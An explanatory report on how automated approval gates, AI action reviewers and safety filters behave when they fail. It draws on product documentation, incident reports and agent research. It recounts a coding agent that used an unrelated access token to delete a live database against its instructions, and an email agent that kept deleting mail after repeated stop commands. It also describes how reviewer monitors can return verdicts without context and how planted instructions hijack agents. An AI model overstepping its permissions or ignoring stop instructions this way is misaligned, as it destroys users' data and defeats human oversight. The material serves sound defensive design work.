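Some commands are unreadable because they depend on information found elsewhere. For instance, a command can delete the folder named in a variable. If the conversation doesn't show the variable's value, the classifier can't determine whether the command would remove a temporary folder or a year of work, so it blocks forced deletions of this kind by default. It lifts the block if the user names the exact path, or if the agent runs the deletion again with the full path written out.

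The second remedy requires no attention from the user, because the agent supplies what the gate was missing. The company with the cleanup job could do the same with some of its 200 unreadable records. If the gate can't open a scanned contract, the job could convert the file and resubmit it before anyone considers adding it to an employee's queue.

A classifier's verdict can also become useless if the command changes after the check. Users can install hooks, small programs that run at set points in a session and may alter a command. If a hook changes a command that the server has already approved, Claude Code can deny the altered command, and the agent can then submit it for a new check. The cleanup job needs a similar rule, since a record may change between the gate's approval and the deletion.

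Repeating a check is harmless, but retrying an action that can't be undone, such as a payment, is dangerous. Claude Code retries many failed requests up to ten times. But Claude Code doesn't retry if the connection breaks after the model has finished writing a command, because the same command could then run twice.

### What Codex does without a verdict

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and needs approval for anything that reaches outside it. With Auto-review, users can let a second agent decide these requests. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex fails closed, meaning the action doesn't run, if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, if the review session breaks down, or if it can't parse the reviewer's answer. Codex reports timeouts separately, but the action doesn't run after a timeout either. The Codex app shows a status such as "Denied" or "Timed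 out" for each review.

*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), an independent article, describes an early failure of this kind ("guardian" is another name for the reviewer). An error in a reply from Microsoft's Azure service caused a review to finish without an assessment, and Codex denied the request. The developers fixed the cause and kept denial as the default.

Another independent article, *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, says that every failed review goes to a person, who can then allow the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrower process. After a denial, Codex sends the reviewer's reasons to the agent, which must find a safer approach or stop and ask. The user can open a list of recent denials and approve one for a single retry, but the reviewer looks at the action again and may still refuse. If the user does nothing, the denial stands, and no request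 waits in a queue for her.

An earlier version of Codex had a more worrying problem. If the user's messages were too long for the reviewer's prompt, Codex replaced the whole conversation with a short notice of the omission. The reviewer still received the proposed action, so it could return a verdict without any record of what the user had asked for or what the agent had just done. Because there was a verdict, the fail-closed rule never applied. The developers later changed Codex to give the reviewer a shortened conversation instead. The cleanup job's gate had the same problem when the list of legal holds failed to load.

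### Why a timeout is not proof of danger

After a denial, Codex instructs its agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. After a timeout, it instead informs the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

The approval rate shows why this is sensible. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests. If timeouts strike at random, then

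P(would be denied | timeout) = P(would be denied) = 7/720 ≈ 1%

Timeouts may not be random, since complicated requests could be both slower to review and more dangerous. But even if requests that deserve a denial were five times as likely to time out, only about 5% of timed-out requests would deserve one. If an agent treated every timeout as a denial, nearly all the plans it abandoned for that reason would be harmless.

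The agent should also respond differently to the two messages. Most requests that time out should pass if the agent waits and tries again, whereas a denied plan needs changing. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials, helped by the reviewer's reasons. A timeout comes with no reasons, so an agent that treated it as a denial could only guess what to change. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* reports that timeouts and denials looked the same in the Codex terminal until April 2026, so users looked for faults in their policies when the cause was a slow network.

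None of this justifies running the action unchecked. If the reviewer would have stopped 1% of such actions, running 100 of them would let through one of those on average, which is far too many for permanent deletions. An agent may also read "not proof of danger" as encouragement to try another route. In Codex, the sandbox limits the damage because any other way out also needs a review. A deletion job may have no sandbox, so its message should say that the check failed, the record must stay, and the job may resubmit it later.

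### OpenAI's advice to developers

Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models don't get Auto-review automatically. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that they check each sensitive action before it runs, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person's approval, and fail closed (block the action) if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The same reasoning applies to any action that is hard to reverse.

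Sample code in the same guide shows how easily a developer can get this wrong. The code is for a filter that rejects mathematics homework, and it blocks a request only if the check's answer is exactly "true". If the checking model crashed, the error would stop the request. But if the model finished without producing an answer, the code would treat the missing answer as "not homework" and let the request through. This hardly matters for homework, but a developer who copied the pattern for a deletion gate would unintentionally build one that fails open.

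The software kit described in the guide also makes it fairly easy to wait for a person. When an action needs approval, the run pauses and the developer can save its state. Someone can approve or reject the action much later, and the run then continues from the same point. A company that wants certain actions to default to review can therefore hold them overnight without keeping a program running or starting the run over.

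### Kubernetes changed its mind

Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across groups of servers, lets administrators gate changes with a separate program called an admission webhook. Kubernetes calls the webhook before creating, altering or deleting anything the administrator has listed. If the call times out or returns an error, the "failurePolicy" setting determines whether the change goes ahead ("Ignore") or is refused ("Fail").

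The default failurePolicy was "Ignore" in v1beta1, the older version of the interface. Version v1, introduced with Kubernetes 1.16 in 2019, changed it to "Fail" and cut the default time limit for a call from 30 seconds to 10. Kubernetes 1.22 removed v1beta1 in 2021. An administrator who had never set failurePolicy and only updated the version number in her file went from a gate that fails open to one that fails closed.

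"Ignore" prevents a slow webhook from holding up the whole cluster. But many webhooks enforce security rules, and a rule that lapses whenever its server is busy gives little protection against someone who can make the server busy. "Fail" fixes that, but it lets a broken webhook block changes across the cluster, including the ones needed to repair it. It also returns an error message to the person or program that requested the change, whereas under "Ignore" the change succeeds and an administrator has to look at logs or metrics to find out that it wasn't checked.

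### Azure answers without the filter

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service normally checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer for harmful content. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and counts as successful, but the reply includes an error indicating that the contents were not filtered.

Microsoft probably chose this default to keep the service available. Its customers run chat assistants and office software on the service, most of what passes through it is harmless, and a filter that blocked everything during an outage would take all those products down. Microsoft also leaves the final decision to the customer, whose application can check for the error and hold the answer back. Without that check, the application is default-to-proceed, and its users can't tell that the answer wasn't filtered.

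This is defensible for text that a person will read and can ignore. It is much less defensible when the application passes the answer to a program, which will then act on it without that check.

### A mail filter with two defaults

ClamAV is a virus scanner that many mail servers use through an add-on called clamav-milter. If the scanner is down or doesn't answer in time, the add-on defers the message by default. The receiving server reports a temporary problem, and the sending server keeps the message and retries, usually for several days before giving up.

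Deferral suits email unusually well. The sender's server keeps the message and tries again later, so the message isn't lost and nobody has to review it. The only drawback is delay, which is acceptable for most emails, although a password reset link might expire in the meantime.

The defaults are the opposite for attachments that the scanner can't read. ClamAV has settings that flag encrypted archives and files that exceed its size limits, but both are off unless the administrator turns them on. A password-protected archive therefore passes if the scanner finds nothing wrong in the parts it can read. Scanning it again later wouldn't help, because the scanner still wouldn't have the password. Businesses have legitimate reasons to encrypt attachments such as salary statements, but attackers can also encrypt a virus to hide it from the scanner.

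By default, ClamAV stops mail when the check is broken but delivers it when only the input is unreadable. A deletion gate should be at least as careful with unreadable input as with a broken check, because the company can repair the check but may never find a missing password.

### Web firewalls and oversized requests

A web application firewall examines requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Examining very large requests would slow the site down. Amazon's AWS WAF inspects only the first part of a request's body, 8 KB for some services and 16 KB or more for others. If the body is longer, the default setting, "Continue", applies the rules only to the part within the limit. An attacker can therefore fill that part with harmless text and put the attack after it.

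Here, too, the gate decides on an input it didn't fully read. Customers often upload photographs and long forms, so blocking every large request would break ordinary websites. Administrators can set a rule to treat oversized requests as matches, which blocks them if the rule's action is to block. Amazon's core set of ready-made rules also includes one that blocks request bodies over 8 KB.

ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, has the opposite default. It rejects any request body above its limit, which is 128 MB unless changed. Few ordinary requests are that large, so a site can fail closed without rejecting many of them, though the server needs more memory and time for each request. The cleanup job's designers could reduce their problem in the same way, by raising the gate's size limit until few records exceed it and keeping those that do.

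### The defaults side by side

| System | Cause of failure | Default | Is a person told? | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Classifier unavailable | Keep | A dim "not run" line | November 2026 |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Answer can't be parsed | Keep | A dim line, but no entry among recent denials | November 2026 |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Conversation too long for its own classifier and can't be shortened, user present | Review | Yes, with a permission prompt | November 2026 |
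| Claude Code, auto mode | Same, no user present | Keep, and the run continues | No prompt | November 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | Timeout | Keep | Status "Timed out" | May 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | Missing or unparseable assessment | Keep | An error message | April and May 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | None (explicit denial, for comparison) | Keep | Status "Denied", with an option to approve one retry | May 2026 |
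| Kubernetes webhook, v1 | Error or timeout | Keep | Error to whoever requested the change | 2019 onwards |
| Azure OpenAI filter | Filter down or too slow | Proceed | Error code for the application only | 2025 |
| ClamAV mail filter | Scanner down | Defer and retry | Entry in the mail server's log | 2025 |
| ClamAV mail filter | Encrypted attachment | Proceed | No | 2025 |
| AWS WAF | Request body too long | Proceed if the first part passes | No | 2025 |

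Only one system in the table sends the item to a person by default, and that person is the user, who is already at the session. This may be largely because vendors don't know whether their customers have anyone available to review. A company that employs reviewers can choose to send items to them.

### A review request that misleads the reviewer

Default-to-review depends on the reviewer getting an accurate description of what she is approving. One developer's gate for anti-money-laundering software shows how a failure can make that description inaccurate. The software proposes five types of action. Depending on the type, the gate asks a person every time, only when a risk score is high enough, or only when the software's confidence is too low.

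When the risk score or another necessary piece of information was missing, the gate cautiously held the action and asked a compliance officer. But the code filled in the rest of the request with fixed values, including one that marked the action as reversible. One of the five actions is filing a suspicious activity report with the authorities, which nobody can recall. The officer would have seen that filing labelled as reversible and might have approved it quickly, assuming she could correct a mistake later.

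The automated tests passed because they checked only that a request appeared, not whether its contents were right. Claude, Anthropic's model, noticed the error while reviewing the code. The developer then stored the facts about each action in one place, so the gate reads "not reversible" from the same entry whether or not the check worked.

That repair works because the gate still had the action's type. It couldn't use the type to look up the missing risk score, so the request should say "risk score: unknown". If the type is missing too, the request should also list reversibility as unknown, and the officer should assume she can't undo the action.

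Leaving a field blank or filling in a typical value is risky even when the value looks harmless. In the same software, a score of 0.8 triggers a review for most people, but a politician or anyone else in a prominent public role triggers one at any score. If the customer's identity were missing and the gate treated them as an ordinary person, it would let a politician's action through at a score of 0.2.

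Cautious defaults can mislead too. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* reports that when Codex's reviewer returned no assessment, Codex rated the request high risk by default. A user who often sees "high risk" on harmless commands will learn to discount the label.

An honest request about the scanned supplier contract would state that the deletion is permanent, that the gate couldn't open the file format, and that the contract's end date is unknown. If the list of legal holds had failed to load, the request would include that too. The employee would then know what she has to find out before deciding.

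### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must draw on, allows different defaults for different failures. Under control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", an organization decides in advance which state a system should fail to for each type of failure, and which information it must preserve. An enhancement to control SC-7 sets a stricter rule for devices that guard a network's boundary, such as firewalls, whose failure must not leave the system in an insecure state.

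Control SI-17, "Fail-Safe Procedures", is the closest match to a deletion gate. NIST says these procedures include alerting operators and giving them specific instructions, such as to restart the system, contact a designated person or do nothing. A gate that keeps every unreadable record and sends one fault report with repair instructions would fit this description well, but one that keeps the records silently would lack the alert.

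The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the reviewer's side. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
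- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

An officer would find it hard to interpret the output correctly if a request called a permanent filing reversible, and she would not notice a malfunction if the gate hid its own failures. The article doesn't say which state is safe, and the designers of a medical system and an archive would have to choose different ones.

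Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain uses in hiring, credit and law enforcement, so an ordinary cleanup job or coding agent would usually fall outside it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start of Article 14's requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

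## Incidents in which a check met bad input or was missing

Product manuals describe what a gate is meant to do when it has no verdict. Company incident reports show what happened when real systems received blank, incomplete or oversized input. In the first three cases below, software treated missing information as a valid instruction to delete something, so no failure default was triggered.

### A blank field that became a deletion date

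In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud, a set of servers reserved for one customer, for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. They left one field blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system filled it in with a fixed one-year term without the staff's knowledge, and deleted the private cloud after the term ended.

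UniSuper has over 600,000 members. TechSpot reports that it lost access to its systems on 2 May 2024 and was fully back online on 15 May. TechSpot also says UniSuper lost access to backups, but Google Cloud states that the backups in its storage service survived and, together with another company's backup software, sped up the recovery. Google has an interest in the milder version, but UniSuper's own statement (2024) refers readers to Google's account, which makes that account more credible.

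Google corrected the software, checked every other private cloud of this type by hand, and retired the internal tool. Google had already automated the tool's work in late 2023, but that did not remove the deletion date the tool had set months earlier.

Default-to-keep would have prevented the loss if the system had read the blank field as "no end date". With that default, if UniSuper had wanted the servers for only one year, Google would have kept running them until somebody noticed. Rejecting the blank field would have been better still, because the person entering the input knew the right value.

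A notice would probably have worked too. Google Cloud sends one before any deletion that a customer requests, but it sent none here because nobody had requested the deletion. UniSuper would have been unlikely to overlook a message that Google was about to delete the servers it was running on, especially since the message wouldn't have been one of 200. The system would still have needed to keep the servers if nobody replied, because the notice might have gone to the mailbox of someone who had left.

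### Missing data taken as permission to delete

In November 2022, the online fashion retailer Zalando took its own shop offline by misspelling "metadata" as "metadpata" in a configuration file (Ocytko and Roccia, 2024, *Tale of 'metadpata'*). A background program used the "metadata" entry to work out which of the company's Amazon cloud accounts should exist. When it didn't find the entry, it acted as if none should exist and began to remove them all.

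DNS entries, which tell browsers where to find a website, were among the first things Zalando's deletion program removed. Customers couldn't reach the shop for a few hours, and most of the engineers lost access to the tools they needed for the repair. Some hurriedly copied entries still stored on their computers. The program ran into an error and stopped early, which limited the damage. Zalando had earlier sped up its deletions to save money, which left less time to notice a mistake.

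Several of the repairs deal with the input. Zalando's systems now reject a configuration file that lacks a mandatory entry, and reviewers see a preview of what a change would do to the infrastructure. The preview helps because it lists the accounts a change would delete, even when the cause is a typo that looks harmless, such as "metadpata".

Other repairs delay deletion. Before the program removes an account, it now cuts off the account's network traffic and DNS for a week, which Ocytko and Roccia call a "scream test". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people notice quickly when a system wrongly locks them out, and the test relies on this by locking them out while Zalando can still restore access. It would miss an account that someone needs only once a quarter.

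Zalando also stopped automatically deleting resources whose removal saves little compared with the harm a wrong deletion could do. This is the cost rule's comparison of D with L. To limit the lost savings, the company monitors each account's costs over the previous seven days and considers deleting resources by hand only if those costs pass a threshold.

The case closest to the cleanup job comes from Tinybird, a company that runs large databases. Tinybird's *How do we deal with cloud orphan objects?* describes a cleanup program that listed every stored object a database was using, then treated any object not on the list as garbage. In some runs, the listing step timed out without reporting an error, and the next steps used the incomplete list and deleted live data.

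A small gap in such a list can do a lot of harm. Suppose a company stores a million objects, of which 50,000 are garbage, and the list omits 1% of the 950,000 live ones. The program will then delete 59,500 objects, of which 9,500 (16%) will be live.

Tinybird found out when its databases tried to read the missing objects and got "file not found" errors. It recovered everything from backups, but this was far harder than it had expected. The deleted objects had identifiers unrelated to the file names in the backups, so staff had to use several sources to match them, and restoring one object sometimes revealed that others were missing. Tinybird has since added stronger checks that a list is complete and improved coordination between the cleanup steps.

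Tinybird points out that its deletion logic was correct, so a check of the logic alone would have found no problem. The gate in the cleanup job likewise works as designed when the list of legal holds fails to load. The program needs evidence that the list is complete, such as a confirmation from every database, and should stop the run if any confirmation is missing. Janitor, a cleanup program built by the database company Pinecone, similarly rechecks every object against fresh information before deleting it, and waits if the information looks out of date. Pinecone's reason is that deleting something live does far more harm than keeping something dead until the next run.

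### Blank fields and an oversized file

In the next two cases, bad input stopped a service. On 12 June 2025, someone at Google made a policy change that contained unintended blank fields. The change affected Service Control, the program that checks requests to Google Cloud, for example to see whether a customer is within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a quota check that couldn't handle blank fields. When the check read them, Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

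According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduced on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the requests failed because the program that had to approve them kept crashing. The report doesn't present this as a choice to fail closed. Google had introduced the new code one region at a time, but no policy made the code run during that rollout, so it went untested. The blank fields then reached every region within seconds.

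Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Recovery in one of the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes because the restarting servers all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. Ventrata had trouble with checkout orders and payments that evening. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also taken down its status page.

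In an early statement, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google described the recovery as bypassing the quota check. Its staff thus made the check fail open by hand. In its report, Google promises to make this automatic, so that requests still go through if a check inside Service Control breaks. It also promises to spread policy data more gradually and improve its code's error handling.

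Failing open is sensible for a quota check, because the worst likely result is that some customers use too much computing power for a few hours. But the systems around Service Control also check that requests are authorized. If that check failed open, a stranger might read or delete a customer's data. The report doesn't list which checks will fail open, and Google's promise is reassuring only if it separates quota checks from authorization checks.

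Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. One of its services scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The service depends on a file that lists the "features", or traits, its model uses. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes, and a change to database permissions filled it with duplicates. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit.

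Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the newer one returned an error page for any traffic that depended on the bot check. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real visitors too. In a deletion gate, the zero would be the more dangerous failure because it looks like an ordinary verdict. Here it did less damage than the error pages because customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

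The main disruption lasted from 11:28 to 14:30 UTC, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019. Diagnosis was slow partly because good and bad files alternated at first, depending on which part of the database had produced them, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Staff ended the outage by stopping the new files, restoring an earlier one and restarting the software.

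In 2026, Cloudflare reported a broader fix. If a system can't read a new configuration, it now keeps using the last valid one where possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no old version is usable, the system fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot check fails open. Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if they cause errors.

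Cloudflare didn't decide that everything should fail open. Its Access product, which controls who can log in to a customer's internal applications, shows why. During the November outage, most people who tried to log in got an error page, and none of them reached an application without authentication. This was a serious inconvenience, but letting everyone in would have been much worse.

### Why deletion is different

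A broken bot check that fails open lets some unwanted programs load web pages, while one that fails closed can cut off a large part of the web. Under the cost rule, D is enormous and L is small, so Cloudflare's choice for that check is right. For the permanent deletion of records, D is small and L is large. If the cleanup job paused for three hours, about as long as Cloudflare's main disruption, storing the 10,000 waiting records would cost roughly $70, far less than one wrong deletion.

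The two mistakes also differ in how long their effects last. Bots that got through while the bot check was down matter very little once it is working again, but restoring a deletion gate doesn't bring back the records it failed to protect.

Whether falling back to the last valid version is safer than failing open depends on what is out of date. If a new version of the gate's classifier won't load, the company can reasonably use last week's version, because the way to recognise a live contract hasn't changed much in a week. Yesterday's list of legal holds is less safe to use, because it lacks any hold that arrived this morning. The gate can keep the records on that list, but it can't delete the others until today's list loads.

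Gradual release also works for deletion, but the trial must not delete anything, because rolling back a rule doesn't restore deleted records. The cleanup job could first test a new rule on 100 records and stop if the rule approves many more deletions than usual. This would have caught Zalando's typo early.

### An undo window in the dashboard but not in the API

In two widely reported accidents in 2026, AI agents deleted data. Neither shows how a gate handles unreadable input. In the first, the agent could delete the data without any check, and in the second, the user's instruction to wait apparently disappeared from the agent's memory.

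PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a test environment. The agent encountered a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume containing the live database in nine seconds.

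Railway kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but only if they were deleted in its dashboard. Deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. The API carried out this command because the token was valid. The case resembles UniSuper's, because Google also attached its safeguard to one way of starting a deletion.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume anyway, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation is plausible, but a language model's account of its own mistake, written afterwards, doesn't establish the cause.

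On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms whose bookings for them were no longer in the system. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he and the firms pieced together the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He published his account before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the rest.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, reports that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane had written that the backups vanished with the volume because Railway stored them in the same place. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate disaster backups for all customers at another site.

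They also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the creation process didn't make it obvious which one to pick. A token that could only change web addresses would have stopped the agent without anyone noticing or approving anything.

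Railway then extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. It also delayed the deletion of the backups. Had that window already covered API deletions, PocketOS would have suffered little harm, because Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, leaving almost the whole 48 hours to reverse it.

It's less certain that a permission prompt would have helped. The command identified the volume only by a long code beginning "3d2c42fb". A developer who saw the command while the agent was working in a test environment might well have assumed the volume was a test volume, as the agent apparently did. To be useful, the prompt would have had to show that the volume held a live database and that nobody could undo the deletion.

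A careful person can make the same mistake. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer found two volumes attached to one database. The customer tried to resolve the conflict by deleting one through the same API command, but deleted the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied in Railway's support forum that the API deleted volumes permanently and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

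The new window has a small drawback. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that volumes stayed visible after being deleted, and kept rerunning the command. Railway explained that the deletions had worked, that the volumes were being kept for 48 hours, and that it had emailed a link for restoring them. A system that keeps deleted items temporarily should display their status where the user will look.

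### An instruction that dropped out of memory

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked it to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

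Her real inbox was much larger. Yue says that it triggered compaction, and that the summary of the conversation left out her instruction. The agent then started deleting emails. Her instruction was the only check on the agent, so without it the default was to proceed.

Willison describes screenshots in which Meta's safety director told her OpenClaw agent not to do it at 6:01 p.m. and to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept running commands. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox and that she had to run to her computer to stop it, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted a large part of the inbox.

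The explanation comes from Yue, and there is no incident report to check it against. She had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed something. Any that remained could have contributed. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages she sent after it had started.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but weeks of successful tests would have reassured most people. Those tests never included an inbox large enough to trigger compaction, much as Google's gradual rollout never ran the faulty quota check. An instruction that exists only in a conversation is weak protection against irreversible actions, because the agent has to retain and follow it. If Yue had given the agent permission to read and label emails but not to delete them, it could not have deleted any, whatever happened to the conversation.

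### Which failures lead to a report

The Railway cases show how much publicity affects the record. Two customers lost a live database through the same API command within eleven days. The first wrote a short forum post that got one answer, and the forum later marked the thread as solved because nobody had added to it. The thread records no recovery. The second wrote a long public post about an AI agent, and Railway changed the API within a week. Railway gave the agent's deletion of the database as the reason in its changelog.

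One person deleted the wrong volume by hand, so the missing window was dangerous for everyone, though someone who relied on press reports would conclude that AI agents were the problem. Two cases are too few to tell how often either kind of accident happens.

Repeated coverage can also make one account look like several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, has an entry on PocketOS that reproduces a news article based on Crane's post. The article says the deletion wiped out months of data, which seemed true until Railway recovered the data. Anyone counting permanent losses would have to check how each case ended.

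Companies are probably also more likely to publish detailed reports on accidents that ended well. Google, Zalando, Tinybird and Railway all restored the service or data, and each could finish its report with a list of improvements. A company that permanently lost its customers' data would have lawyers advising it to publish less. The reports also can't show whether the repairs work. Cloudflare says its changes would have prevented the November outage, which seems likely for that file, but the next failure will probably start somewhere else.

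Harm from silently keeping things rarely appears in incident reports, because nothing breaks and a company still paying to store useless data has no incident to report. Tinybird's report is an exception. Before the accident, faulty references had protected several petabytes of useless data from deletion, and the company paid to store it without noticing how much had built up. Deleting it cut the storage bill by about 45%. Tinybird published that figure because the cleanup had succeeded and then nearly gone badly wrong.

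Careless approvals are even harder to find. Zalando's typo arrived in a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it takes effect. Ocytko and Roccia note that reviewers often misjudge changes to such powerful tools because they expect the tools to act only on what the change was meant to affect. But they don't say who reviewed Zalando's change or how closely. When an approval leads to the loss of a single record, there may be no investigation. If the employee in the cleanup job approves the deletion of a contract that runs until next year, the log will show an ordinary approved deletion. A colleague who looks for the contract months later may assume that nobody scanned it.

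## Tests of ways to protect irreversible operations with fewer reviews

Railway's undo window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. A gate designed around this limit could have let those run and sent a person only the deletions made through the API, which were permanent. Researchers and companies have tried several versions of this idea, and have also tried letting software do most of the reviewing.

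### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from November, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
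| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action counts as restorable only if the system recorded the complete earlier state, the agent can write that state back with the permissions it already has, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A log that lists only the names of the contracts the cleanup job deleted would not meet the first condition, because it lacks their contents.

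If the classifier doesn't recognize a tool, it assigns R4. If an argument is missing or matches none of the rules, the call keeps the class of the worst thing the tool can do. A rule may lower the class only for a narrowly defined harmless form of the call. For example, a rule can't lower the class of a database command just because it begins with SELECT. Such a command normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

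*L3M* (2026) describes a similar approach in software for running agents. The software computes how reversible a tool is from the kinds of effect the tool can have, and treats any kind it has no entry for as irreversible. A developer may declare a tool harder to undo than its effects imply, but if the developer declares it easier to undo, the software does not start.

A company can also lower an action's class by making a backup first. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the action returns to its original class unless the system confirms the backup before the action runs. When they made the backup unavailable in their file tests, the edit never ran. But the classifier checks only that the confirmation exists. It doesn't make the backup and can't verify that the backup is complete.

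### Better coverage, but no fewer requests

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs in which agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked in simulated settings such as banking, office work and customer service. In 949 runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read, and the other 1,209 were harmless. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of these.

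Their gate also keeps track of the session. Once the agent has read data, the gate treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless someone has approved the destination in advance. For every recorded call, they worked out whether a given rule would have asked a person for approval:

| Rule for asking | Attack actions held for approval (of 29) | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
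| Only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard with file backups | 29 | 1,903 |
| Session guard, with web pages as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard held all 29 attack actions, but it made nine more review requests than the simple rule of asking before any action that writes. Only the rule for high-severity actions saved reviewers much attention, and it let 20 of the 29 attack actions through.

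All 11 of the extra attack actions depend on how the replay treats opening a web page. An agent can leak a secret this way, even though it looks like reading, by putting the secret into the address it requests. If the replay counts opening a page as an ordinary read, the guard does no better than the simple rule.

All 11 cases also come from a simulated Slack workspace. In the harmless Slack runs, the guard raised requests from 34 to 47. The total barely changes because 1,819 of the 1,904 requests come from customer-service runs, which had no attacks and produced equally many requests under both rules. In the four settings with attacks, the guard raised requests in harmless runs from 76 under the simple rule to 85, an increase of 12%.

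Holding an action for approval doesn't prevent it either, because the user may approve it. If users caught these actions as rarely as Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught dangerous commands, the 29 approval requests would stop about four attacks.

Backups removed only one review request from the harmless runs. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for a private backup, and 14 of those were in runs with planted instructions. Sorting actions into classes reduces the review load only where the system can make many of them restorable, and these agents mostly took other kinds of action.

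### Who decides what is reversible

The classes depend on accurate labels. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry of 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. Of the 148 that received a rating, 75 matched the registry, 67 were rated harder to undo than the registry listed, and six were rated easier. For 139 of the 148, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so the review was not an independent check and the 51% match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy.

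The review differed most from the registry on tools labeled restorable, where differences matter most for a gate. Of the 31 tools with that label, the review kept one and moved the other 30 to classes in which the gate would ask a person. At the severe end, it kept 30 of 34 tools at R4. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a change automatically sends someone a notification, the notification doesn't count under the specification, but a cautious reviewer may treat it as a disclosure that nobody can take back.

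*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype with a coarser scheme that leaves less room for disagreement. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file but not before scrolling down a page. Clicking a button is marked "maybe" because it could open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. This covers buttons that no registry could list, but it adds another check that can time out or get the answer wrong.

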